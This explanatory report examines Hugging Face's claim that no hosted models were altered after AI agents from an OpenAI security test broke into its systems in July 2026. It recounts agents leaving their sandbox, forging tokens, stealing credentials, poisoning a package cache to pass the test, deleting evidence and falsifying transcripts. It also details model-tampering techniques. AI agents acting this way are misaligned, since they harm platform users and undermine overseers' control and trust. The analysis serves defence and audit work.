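# How much to trust a platform's claim that no hosted models were altered

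## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and what a model platform stores

A model platform is an online service that stores trained AI models for other people to download and run. The best known is Hugging Face's Hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the world's main place since 2019 for sharing open-weight models, whose makers publish the files needed to run them.

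In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Three days after cutting them off, Hugging Face announced that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. A platform's statement that an intruder did not alter its hosted models is a non-tampering claim. Whether such a claim is true matters to anyone who downloads models, because an altered model can behave as before on nearly every input and its users may never notice. How much to trust the claim depends on what the platform checked and what the intruder could change.

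### What a hosted model consists of

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers stored in files that determine what the model does. A large language model has billions of weights, and its files can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The weights are unusable without a few smaller files: a configuration that gives the model's dimensions, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model processes, and sometimes program code that runs on the downloader's own machine. The platform keeps all of these files in a versioned folder called a model repository.

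"Versioned" means that the platform keeps earlier states of the folder as well as the current one. Each saved state is called a revision, and its name is an identifier computed from the repository's contents and history, so different contents give a different name. A hash, or digest, identifies a single file in a similar way. It is a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if any bit of the file changes, so two people can check that they hold the same hundred-gigabyte file by comparing one line of text.

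To upload a model, a user needs an access token, a secret string that lets its holder act on the platform as a given user or service. The user's software sends the token with the files. The platform checks that the token is valid and permits writing, then stores the files and records a new revision. It can't tell who is holding the token, so a stranger who finds one on a public web page can use it as its owner could until somebody revokes it.

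Most people download a model with a line of code that names its repository, and the software fetches the newest revision unless they specify a different one. If someone replaced the weights in a popular repository, they would not have to persuade anyone to install the new file, because the next routine download would deliver it under the old name. Copies downloaded earlier would not change.

### How large the platform is, and how few models carry the traffic

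In its spring report on the platform, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and more than 500,000 public datasets. The 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each. These are the company's own figures, but outsiders can compare them with data from Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face. They published the Hub's weekly download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

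The Hub has since grown to 2.96 million public model repositories, 1.5% of which accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), which summarizes a later Hugging Face analysis covering January to August 2026. The same summary says 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, far above the "about half" in the spring report, so the two analyses presumably counted differently. In both, a small minority of models accounts for most downloads.

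A platform could cover about half of all downloads by carefully examining 200 models. Checking 1.5% of the 2.96 million repositories would mean checking roughly 44,000, which is a lot of work for people but not for a program. A claim about all hosted models covers nearly three million repositories, and for most of them hardly anyone has a copy to compare with the hosted version. Download counts are also only a rough guide to harm, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to millions of customers.

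### The intrusion, from 8 to 13 July

The intruders were AI models that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had connected the models to tools so that they could work as agents, issuing commands without a person approving each step. In its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release. The research model did most of what followed. Both ran with reduced safeguards because the test was meant to measure their full ability.

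The test environment was supposed to have no open route to the internet, but on 8 July agents found one through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

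The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July through the part of the platform that processes datasets uploaded by users. An agent published a dataset constructed so that one of the processing servers, called dataset-server workers, exposed its own files, including credentials. Later that day, an agent got a worker to run commands. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 of these workers and gained full control of at least one of the underlying machines.

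From there the agents moved to other systems, mostly with credentials they found along the way. Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that shared software manages together. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used a stolen credential to list some 54 destinations connected to Hugging Face's cluster-access tool, and gained access equivalent to an administrator's. OpenAI describes the access at that point as a read-only inventory. Within hours, though, agents had started their own programs in two connected clusters, and at least one of these programs could access the host machine's disk. The agents went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

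The technology company noze, in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, traces the jump to a shared service account that somebody had mistakenly put in the administrators' group. The agents also used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network, where they could reach 181 enrolled devices.

On 12 and 13 July they mostly used what they had collected. They copied private benchmark files, downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's source code and gathered credentials for its cloud accounts, code hosting and internal messaging. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and the last action it recovered dates from 14:14 UTC that day. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the whole recovered campaign of about 17,600 actions lasted about four and a half days, including preparation on an outside server from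 9 July. Activity inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure lasted about two and a half days.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it could not say which model had driven the agents. OpenAI connected its own test to the breach on 20 July, informed Hugging Face, and told the public a day later.

### What the agents had the power to change

Dataset workers process datasets, so breaking into them does not by itself give anyone control over a model's weights. But several of the credentials the agents obtained had write permission, and some of these came much closer to the hosted models than others.

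On 10 July, before the break-in, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform, then posted the credentials to a message board the agents had improvised, where agents in later test runs could pick them up. A credential of this sort normally lets its holder upload a new revision to the repositories its owner controls. OpenAI does not identify the 14 accounts in its narrative of the intrusion. If they belonged to hobbyists, the models at risk were few and obscure, but the risk would be greater if even one account had write access to a widely used model. An upload made this way is recorded in the repository's history as a new revision under the owner's name.

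Forged tokens are harder to assess. Inside a large platform, one service often proves to another what it is allowed to do by presenting a token, a short message signed with a secret key. The receiving service accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone who copies the key can make tokens that work. noze reports that the agents took such a key from a cluster's stored secrets and then made their own short-lived tokens, so they no longer needed to steal any. OpenAI documents one use, on 12 July, when an agent presented a token forged from Hugging Face's production signing material and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another security benchmark.

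Hugging Face's systems accepted a forged token as permission to read a private file in somebody else's account. The most important open question for the trustworthiness of hosted models is whether they would also have accepted one as permission to change a model repository. OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion does not settle this, and neither do noze or Dubach. If the key used to sign the forged tokens was kept solely for narrow tokens, such as one that lets a worker open a particular private dataset, the agents could only have read files with their forgeries. If it also signed tokens that carry all of a user's permissions, the agents could have written to any repository on the Hub, including the 200 that account for half of the downloads, and the 14 exposed accounts would hardly matter by comparison.

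According to OpenAI's report, on 11 July an agent recovered a pair of credentials for cloud storage, found that they worked, and identified the bucket (a named storage area at a cloud provider) they belonged to. OpenAI does not say there what the bucket contained or whether the credentials allowed writing. It may well have held only temporary files for the dataset service. But a platform's repositories are ultimately kept in this kind of storage, and a change made directly in storage would bypass the upload process that records a new revision.

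The agents could also write to some of Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, they took over an automated account on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and that account had permission to change files and propose changes for merging. OpenAI writes that on 13 July agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft proposal and triggered the automatic tests that run on new code, and that the proposal ended without a merge, release or deployment. Hugging Face describes the changes to the repository somewhat differently. Although source code is separate from the hosted models, it determines which bytes a person receives when they request one, so an unnoticed change to it could have affected every repository at once.

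Dubach notes that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, although the agents opened one secret object that contained 136 keys. The agents also read an internal database of the dataset service. Hugging Face found no sign on the machines it examined that they had written to it.

The agents did write to the platform. They ran their command channel through a public dataset on the Hub, with the commands in one file and the results in others. One agent placed rows from a private dataset in a public one. Another, in OpenAI's words, "repurposed a public Hugging Face dataset repository" to hold pieces of an encrypted private archive. OpenAI also lists "writing to repositories" among the research model's actions but does not specify whose repositories or what type. As early as 26 May, in an unrelated training run, agents had used exposed user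 tokens to create a repository and set up a small relay program on the Hub.

Where OpenAI describes in detail what the agents wrote or changed, they were trying to break in (the specially constructed dataset), extend their access (the change to the source code), or move data and commands. None of these cases involved a model's weights. Changing somebody's language model would not have brought the agents any closer to a benchmark answer. This is a decent reason to think tampering unlikely, and probably the best one in the public record, but it depends on the agents' motive. They did alter things when doing so helped with a task, as when one of them substituted a container image in OpenAI's own package cache. The argument would not apply to a breach by somebody who wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

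### What Hugging Face claimed on 16 July

The first public statement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". (Spaces are small web applications that users host on the platform.) It also said that the company's "software supply chain (container images and published packages) was verified clean". Container images are bundles of software that run on servers, and published packages are libraries that other people install.

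In this sentence, Hugging Face reports a check of its images and packages and the result, but for models it says only that it found nothing, without saying where or how thoroughly it looked. The disclosure does not mention comparing hashes, reviewing the revision histories of repositories or testing any model. The word "public" also excludes private repositories, which companies use for models they do not want to share, and the one documented use of a forged token was against a private file.

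Hugging Face was still assessing whether the breach had affected customer or partner data, and promised to contact them directly if it had. It had revoked and replaced the credentials and tokens it knew to be affected. As a precaution, it had also begun replacing secrets more widely, and it recommended that all users replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. For uploads made with a stolen user token, this review may be the best check available, since a repository's owner knows better than anyone which revisions are genuine, but it does little for repositories whose owners no longer monitor them.

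Hugging Face made the claim on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and told the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI does not say how many it found in total.

### What the timeline of 27 July added

Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a much longer technical account, repeated the claim about models in a stronger form. In the extracts reproduced by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets of benchmark solutions, and then states: "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". This version drops the reference to evidence, which turns a report of finding nothing into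 a statement about what happened.

Hugging Face later softened the sentence next to the one about models, but left the one about models unchanged. The version quoted on 3 August in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) says that the names and files of the five datasets "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks. Dubach dates the edit to 30 July and approves of it because a dated correction lets readers see what changed.

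Hugging Face did explain the basis for several of its other conclusions. According to noze's summary of the timeline, published container images and packages matched their expected digests, a review of the source code found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to automated workflows, and records of network traffic ruled out bulk copying of the internal database. These explanations give a reader something specific to question, such as where the expected digests came from and whether the intruder could have reached them.

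The long extracts that skybrian reproduced and the accounts by noze and Dubach give no such explanation for hosted models. They do not describe how Hugging Face checked the models or indicate how many it checked. noze simply lists models among the things not affected. METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), does not provide this information either, because it covers the agents' behavior rather than the state of the files on the Hub.

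The timeline gives a hint of how Hugging Face may have reached its conclusion. The company reconstructed the agents' actions chiefly from logs retrieved from the outside server the agents had used as a base, and matched these with its own records from the dataset workers and the platform's programming interface. It then used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to decode most of the disguised commands. If none of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions touched a model repository, the company could have concluded, without opening any weights files, that no model was affected. That reasoning would be legitimate, but its strength would depend on how complete the logs were, and Hugging Face described them as "some of the agent logs". The company may equally have compared the hash of every weights file on the Hub with an older record. The published wording is compatible with both procedures, which would justify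 quite different degrees of trust.

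## What counts as an altered model

In its statement of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported no evidence of "tampering" with models but did not define the word. An intruder can make a download harmful in several ways besides changing the numbers in a weights file, which is what most readers will take "tampering" to mean. Most of these other methods leave the stored weights unchanged.

A useful definition is that someone alters a hosted model if they change what people would receive when they request it, and the model's publisher did not knowingly agree to the new content. A substitution counts even if nobody has downloaded the substitute yet. It also counts if the intruder acted under the publisher's name or tricked the publisher into approving the change. A publisher's own update is not an alteration, however bad the new version is.

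The kinds of alteration described below overlap, because some are defined by what changes and others by how the change reaches the downloader. If an intruder uses a stolen access token to replace a tokenizer, for example, the alteration is of two kinds.

### Weights and the files around them

The most obvious alteration is overwriting the stored weights. If an intruder did this directly in the platform's storage, the repository's history would not show it, and nobody could spot the change by reading the file, since it contains only numbers.

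The smaller files in the repository are easier to edit, and changing them can do as much damage. A language model produces a series of numbers called token IDs, and the tokenizer looks up each one in a vocabulary to find the text it stands for. On the Hub, this vocabulary is usually in a plain text file named tokenizer.json. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) showed how much an attacker can achieve by editing a single entry. Divyanshu, a researcher at the AI security company HiddenLayer, used Microsoft's language model Phi-4.

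In Phi-4's vocabulary, token 1684 stands for "://", the characters that follow "https" in a web address. Divyanshu replaced them with a longer string containing the address of a proxy, a server that receives requests and passes them on. The model still predicted the same token IDs, but every web address it wrote now led through the proxy, which could record the traffic. Another edit replaced the command "ls", which lists the files in a folder, with one that deletes a settings file, so a user who asked the model to list a folder would have lost that file.

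The most elaborate edit concerned tool calls, a model's requests for the surrounding software to run a program or fetch a page. Phi-4 ends each list of tool calls with a closing bracket. Divyanshu added an extra call to the bracket's vocabulary entry, which sent the machine's access keys and passwords to an outside server. The server's reply included an instruction never to mention the extra call, and the model followed it. The user saw the original request completed as normal.

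Divyanshu had edited the tokenizer file beforehand, so these demonstrations show what a changed tokenizer can do, but not how an intruder would get one into someone else's repository. In describing a tokenizer weakness, NVIDIA also assumes an attacker with enough privileges to edit the file. Such an attacker needs few extra tools, because a tokenizer is far easier to read and edit than a file of weights.

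The attack works with three common file formats. Models in the Safetensors and ONNX formats load the vocabulary from tokenizer.json, while a GGUF file contains both the vocabulary and the weights. A GGUF file can therefore change while its weights stay the same, so a claim that the weights are unaltered does not establish that the file is unaltered.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, does not regenerate the vocabulary, so models that other people build from an altered copy would inherit the change. These models would not count as altered, because their repositories have delivered the same content from the start, and restoring the original model would not remove the change from them. Divyanshu reports no fix, and there is no obvious bug, since the tokenizer does what its vocabulary file specifies. The advice is to check and sign the whole package instead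 of the weights alone.

An attacker could also tamper with other companion files. A chat template arranges a conversation into the single string the model receives, so an edited template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation. An edited configuration could change how the model runs. If the downloader's software executes program code from the repository, that code can do whatever the downloader could do on the same machine.

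### Names that lead to different content

Software requests a model by a name made up of an account name and a model name. This name specifies where to find the model, but doesn't guarantee who controls that location now. Saraf and Balassiano found that a stranger could take over some of these names without breaking into anything. They work at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and published their findings in *Model Namespace Reuse* on 3 September 2025.

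When somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. The new holder can then create a model with the same name as one the old account hosted. Programs that still request the old model by name will download the new one.

If the old model disappeared, those programs will have been failing with an error in the meantime, which gives their owners a chance to notice. A transfer of ownership is more dangerous. When an organisation moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so programs keep working. But if the organisation later deletes its old account and a stranger registers the account name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect. Users are then switched from the genuine model to the substitute without any interruption or error message.

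Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services that offer models from the Hub to their own customers. They found models in Google's Vertex AI catalogue that Google still listed as verified although the original accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their own machine. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, which had only limited reach within Google's cloud. The same procedure worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They removed the code from both models afterwards.

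A search of GitHub found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names a stranger could claim. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also offered several such models. A person could therefore receive a substituted model without ever visiting Hugging Face.

Google has scanned for orphaned models every day since Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and it blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September that the risk still existed. Developers can protect themselves by requesting a specific revision instead of whichever model is currently available under that name.

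When a stranger registers an abandoned name, it is less clear who counts as the publisher. The platform's rules make the stranger the rightful holder of the name and let them upload any permitted content. But the people whose programs request the name chose it because of the original publisher, who never agreed to the new content. For these downloaders, the new content therefore counts as an alteration, even though nobody broke in and the platform's records are in order.

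An intruder could also redirect a name that is still in use. Services that host container images let users attach tags, which are readable names that each point to one image. According to OpenAI, in July 2026 a GPT-5.6 agent used exposed credentials to add a new tag to an existing repository on an outside service. Adding a tag doesn't change what other users download. If the agent had been able to move an existing tag to another image, everyone who relied on that tag would have received the new image at their next download.

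### Different bytes from intact storage

A platform can also deliver a file that differs from the one it stores. An intruder who controlled the software that answers download requests could send an altered file to one company and the genuine file to everyone else. Each stored file would pass inspection, and other users who compared their downloads would find nothing wrong. For an attacker interested in a single target, this would be safer than changing a file that thousands of people download.

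The nearest documented case comes from OpenAI's own systems and involved a container image instead of a model. OpenAI ran a package service, JFrog's Artifactory, that fetched software from outside and kept copies in a cache for later requests. When a request comes in, the cache has to work out what to fetch and what name to save it under. Agents found a flaw that let a specially written request make the cache fetch one thing and save it under a name that didn't match.

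The agents began the attack on 9 July by publishing their own image in an account on an outside service. They then sent Artifactory the special request. According to OpenAI, Artifactory fetched the image and saved it under the name of a trusted image belonging to the CyberGym benchmark. The agents were trying to pass a test that required them to gain control of a target machine. If the target had started from the substituted image, it would have run their commands and they would have passed.

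OpenAI confirmed the substitution had worked. It found no evidence that any other workload had downloaded or run the image, and it says this attack played no part in the breach of Hugging Face.

The agents did not need to touch the genuine image at its source, so an investigator who examined only the source could have found it intact. Anyone who requested the image through OpenAI's cache would still have received something else. The same could happen with models, since companies often keep local copies of what they download. Anyone who downloaded a model through a poisoned cache would receive an altered one, and the platform could not see this or honestly rule it out. At best, a platform's claim that no models were altered can cover files only until they leave the platform.

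OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran. It also reported the flaws to JFrog and helped test the patches. Willison (2026) counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff in the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15. Companies that run their own copy of Artifactory aren't protected by the update until they install it.

### Uploads with somebody else's credentials

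An intruder who has a publisher's access token doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the platform. In November 2023, Lanyado of Lasso Security measured how many such tokens were publicly exposed (*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, 2023). He searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings that looked like Hugging Face tokens. GitHub displayed only the first 100 results of any search, so he repeated the search with every possible pair of letters at the start of the token until each list was short enough to read in full. He then sent each token to a Hugging Face service that reports its owner and permissions.

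Lanyado found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's account. The organisations included Meta, which publishes the Llama models, as well as EleutherAI and BigScience, which publish Pythia and Bloom. To demonstrate write access, he created a new model repository named "test" in Meta's Llama account.

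Lanyado reports no change to an existing model, and an empty test repository harms nobody. But he says the tokens gave full read and write access to the repositories of all three organisations, so he could have replaced a model that millions of people had downloaded.

Meta, Google, Microsoft and others revoked their tokens on the day he told them. Hugging Face closed a related gap that had let an officially retired type of token keep downloading private models. After a later breach of its Spaces service, the company removed organisation-wide tokens and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*.

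These measures did not end the problem. In July 2026, an agent found 14 working credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, where the company's scanning had the best chance of catching them.

The reason to define alteration by the publisher's consent is to cover uploads made with a stolen token. If a platform instead defines tampering as a write that its access rules should have refused, such an upload doesn't count, because the token was valid and the rules allowed it. The platform could then sincerely report that nobody had tampered with the model. A forged token raises the same problem, though the owner need not have leaked anything.

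### Files that the platform makes itself

Some of the files in a repository do not come from the publisher. Many older models use a PyTorch format that can contain code, which runs as soon as someone loads the file. Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a format that holds only numbers, as a safer replacement and set up a service to convert models to it. The service loaded the old file, wrote a new one and had an official bot propose adding it to the repository. Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, and the owner decided whether to accept the proposal.

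HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (21 February 2024) showed that the conversion service was open to the attack it was meant to prevent. To convert a file, the service had to load it, and loading it ran any code inside. HiddenLayer built a PyTorch model containing such code and first tried it on a local copy of the service. The conversion failed because the service checked whether the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%, and the added code made them do so. Since the code ran before the check, the researchers had it replace the checking function with a harmless one.

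The live service then processed the modified file and created a proposal as usual. HiddenLayer also got the live service to contact an outside web address. Any code running in the service could access the bot's token, so an attacker could have sent the token out the same way and used it to make proposals to every repository on the platform under the official bot's name. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token.

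The researchers also tested whether an attacker could stay in the service and corrupt other people's conversions. They used an imitation of the service that they had built on Hugging Face, and a function they replaced there was still replaced after they reloaded the page. They concluded that an attacker could alter every model converted afterwards. This conclusion is plausible but weaker than the rest of their argument, because they did not test it on the real service.

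An owner who received a corrupted conversion would have had little reason to refuse it. The bot was official, it offered its conversions as a security improvement, and nobody can judge a file of weights by looking at it. HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by the bot. Google had accepted one of these for an image model with more than 3.8 million downloads in the preceding month, though HiddenLayer saw no sign of tampering with that model.

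A faithful conversion does not alter a model, because it changes only the file format and keeps the weights the same. A corrupted conversion does alter it, even if the owner clicked "accept", because the owner agreed only to a new format. The publisher's original file can remain unchanged alongside the corrupted one.

HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing, but its report does not record what Hugging Face changed in response. The dataset servers where the July 2026 intrusion began do similar work, so the agents could have reached the previews and other files that Hugging Face derives from datasets more easily than any converted model.

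### Models that were malicious when published

In May 2026 a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word, but it also contained a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The repository had recorded 244,000 downloads before its removal, according to CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026).

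Nobody altered this model. Everyone who requested it received what its publisher had uploaded, and OpenAI's genuine release was unaffected. If Hugging Face had announced that week that no hosted model had been altered, the claim could have been true without helping anyone who had installed the fake. The same applies when a publisher hides a backdoor in a model before releasing it. A non-tampering claim covers only whether a model is still what its publisher released, so users need another way to judge whether the publisher deserves trust.

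### How far Hugging Face's sentence reaches

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". Models, datasets and Spaces are the three types of repository on the Hub, so "models" most naturally means whole model repositories, including their tokenizers and code. It could mean only the weights, but that reading is strained.

The word "public" leaves out private repositories. The timeline of 27 July, as noze summarises it, uses the phrase "customer-facing", which could well include the private models that customers store on the platform, or could just mean the public ones. Hugging Face did not define either term.

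The table shows whether the 16 July wording covers each kind of change. It does not assess how well Hugging Face checked.

| What happens | Does the sentence cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone overwrites the stored weights | Yes | This is tampering in the ordinary sense |
| A name leads to different content | Yes if an intruder redirects the name; no if a stranger registers an abandoned one | Registering a free name involves no intrusion and breaks no access rule |
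| Selected downloaders receive different bytes while storage stays intact | Unclear | The sentence may refer to stored files only or to deliveries as well |
| Someone changes the tokenizer, chat template, configuration or code | Yes, on the natural reading | These files belong to the model repository |
| Someone uploads a malicious version with stolen or forged credentials | Unclear | The platform may have recorded it as an ordinary upload by the owner |
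| The platform's own conversion produces a corrupted file | Unclear | The publisher's original is intact, and the owner may have accepted the new file |
| The model was malicious when published | No | Nobody changed it |
| Any of these changes affects a private model | No on the wording of 16 July; unclear on that of 27 July | "Public" excludes private models, while "customer-facing" may include them |

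## From "no evidence of tampering" to "no tampering"

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with hosted models. That describes the result of a search, but people who download models want to know whether the files are genuine. To conclude that nobody altered a model, a reader has to assume that Hugging Face would have found signs of any alteration. The conclusion then follows, but the assumption may be false.

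For a company that looks for tampering by studying its logs, the conditional depends on five premises:

1. The company knows what the intruder could reach.
2. Any change to a model would have left a record.
3. The records are complete, and nobody has altered them.
4. The company examined all of them.
5. Its examiners could tell a malicious change from an owner's normal update.

An altered model could go unnoticed if any one of these assumptions is false. A company would not need to rely on most of them if it could compare every model file with a fingerprint recorded before the breach.

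### What the wording commits the company to

In a single sentence, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" for models and "verified clean" for its container images and published packages. A company can truthfully say it has no evidence of tampering even if it never looked, but "verified" requires a check that succeeded. If models had gone through the same check as packages, one phrase would have been enough for both. Most likely, in the three days since cutting off the agents, the company had managed to check its own images and packages but not millions of model repositories.

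News coverage soon lost the distinction. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company "hasn't seen evidence" of tampering with models, datasets, Spaces or its software supply chain, which understates the company's claim about the supply chain. Other summaries overstate the findings. Dubach writes that Hugging Face found no write to an internal database "from the nodes it examined", but noze writes that the agents read the database and never wrote to it, omitting that the finding covers only some machines.

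Hugging Face itself made a stronger claim on 27 July, writing that no other customer-facing models "were affected". The company is more cautious in the surrounding passage, which Schneier reproduces. It counts only the actions "that we were able to recover" and says it deciphered "most of the agent payloads", the commands and data the agents had disguised. Unless Hugging Face had other evidence that it did not describe, it had no reason to be more certain about the models than about the actions it had reconstructed.

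### How far the agents could reach

Investigators look for damage in the places they think an intruder could reach. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets", several credentials and several internal clusters. Its timeline of 27 July added the private network and source code. In August, OpenAI described the forged token that opened a private file in a user's account. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation based on links the agents had left on public websites, reported that the agents had also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages. Hugging Face may have known all this long before the public did, but by its own account it had not finished assessing the effect on customer data when it first made the claim about models.

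Stolen credentials make it especially hard to establish how far an intruder got. A company can list the machines the intruder entered, but someone who has copied a credential can use it from any computer, on any service that accepts it. OpenAI also lists "archive-based arbitrary-write testing" among the research model's actions. The phrase normally refers to making archives that place files outside the intended folder when a program unpacks them. OpenAI doesn't say there which systems the agents tried this on or whether it worked.

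Investigators of a breach can usually study only the victim's records, but for this one they also have OpenAI's transcripts of what its agents did and how they reasoned. An agent that replaced a model would probably have left the command in its transcript, and may well have told the other agents on their message board. METR reviewed about 1,300 of these transcripts, but the extent of the compromise was outside its remit. Searching the transcripts for writes to model repositories and publishing the result would do more to establish the agents' reach than another list of affected servers.

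Hugging Face told the Swarm traces investigators that it had revoked all the exposed access keys in July. Revoking the keys prevents anyone from using them again but doesn't undo any change already made with them.

### Whether a change would leave a record

Changes made through the normal upload process leave a record. For example, according to noze, the agents hid compressed data in the commits (saved sets of changes) and branches (separate lines of commits) of public datasets on the Hub. The platform stored this data as it would any other upload, so investigators could find it afterwards.

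A review of repository histories would miss changes that bypass the upload process, such as a file replaced directly in cloud storage or altered on its way to the downloader.

Cloud providers can log writes to storage separately from the repository history, though often only if the customer has turned this logging on. With such a log, Hugging Face could check whether anything other than its own upload service had written to the storage that holds model files. It could likewise use logs of the software running on the download servers to check whether files were altered during delivery. The premise is therefore reasonable for a platform that keeps all these records, but for one that keeps only revision histories, it covers only attacks that look like uploads.

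### Whether the records are complete

Hugging Face took much of its evidence from the outside server that the agents used as a base. The agents had full administrative control of that server, so they could have deleted or rewritten its logs before the company retrieved them. On 16 July the company said it had analysed "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events, but by 27 July it described this evidence as "some of the agent logs" from the server. "Full" may have meant everything the company had at the time.

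Swarm traces reports that these agents tried to delete evidence of their exploits. METR found that in OpenAI's transcripts of its own agents, the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7%, always in small tests. Those transcripts are separate from Hugging Face's logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* recommends the standard remedy of keeping records where the party under observation can't write to them. It matters a great deal whether Hugging Face's platform logs were kept this way, because the agents had administrative access to several of its clusters.

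The best reply is that Hugging Face also had its own records and matched the agents' logs against them. To hide an action, an agent would have had to remove it from both.

The Swarm traces investigation provided a further, unplanned test of Hugging Face's records. The agents had used a link-shortening service to store pieces of code, with each link holding one piece and the address of the next. The investigators followed these chains and reassembled more than 80,000 payloads. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links until the investigators reported it in September, but it said the payloads duplicated ones it already had. If its records had large gaps, a separate collection of this size would probably have exposed some. This is evidence that the records are complete, but Hugging Face did the comparison itself, and the links contain only what the agents sent that way. An agent with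 a forged token could have changed a model without using the link shortener.

A platform can also deliberately measure how complete its data is. METR did this by picking 100 messages at random from its agents' message board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages, but a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts had small gaps.

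Hugging Face could take a random sample of the agents' actions known from one source and look for them in another. If it sampled 300 actions and found them all, it could be about 95% confident that the second source was missing fewer than 1% of the actions known from the first. But that calculation works only for accidental gaps. An intruder who deletes a single record will choose the one that matters, and a random sample would almost certainly miss the deletion.

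### Whether anyone examined them all

A company can have a record without being able to read it. The agents compressed much of their data, scrambled it with a secret key and split it into pieces. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets. When the investigators reproduced the key, they recovered four times as many from the same logs.

That 25% is a share of the secrets the better method found, so it doesn't measure how many that method missed. Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the payloads, so some remain undeciphered. If one of these contained a credential with write access to models, the company's account of what the agents could reach would be wrong too.

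There was also too much material for people to read. Hugging Face had AI agents analyse the log and says they did in hours what would usually take days. METR relied on AI agents for the same reason and found them unreliable. One missed a large amount of the data while preparing a figure, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR's experience makes "we analysed the full log" a weaker assurance when an AI model did the reading and nobody reports how people checked its work. It doesn't give an error rate for Hugging Face's analysis, because METR was using a different model on a much larger body of text.

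Checking whether models were altered doesn't require decoding every payload, though. The agents scrambled what they sent each other, but this didn't hide the platform's own record of which account changed which repository and when. An ordinary program could list every change to a model repository from 8 to 13 July without an AI model interpreting anything. If Hugging Face made that list from intact logs, the unread payloads matter much less.

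### Telling an attack from an update

Most entries on such a list would be genuine updates, and an upload made with a stolen token would look like one of them. There are many credentials to steal. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reported 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on the platform. They gave access to many kinds of service, including cloud storage and databases, and some let their holder push code into widely installed software.

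METR describes a case from the breach that shows how an examiner can go wrong. An agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to one of Hugging Face's private source repositories, with an innocuous and inaccurate description. One of METR's AI analysts later read the agent's transcript and summarised the episode without making clear that the behaviour was malicious. The analyst had access to the agent's reasoning, whereas somebody reviewing the repository's history would have had only the innocuous description.

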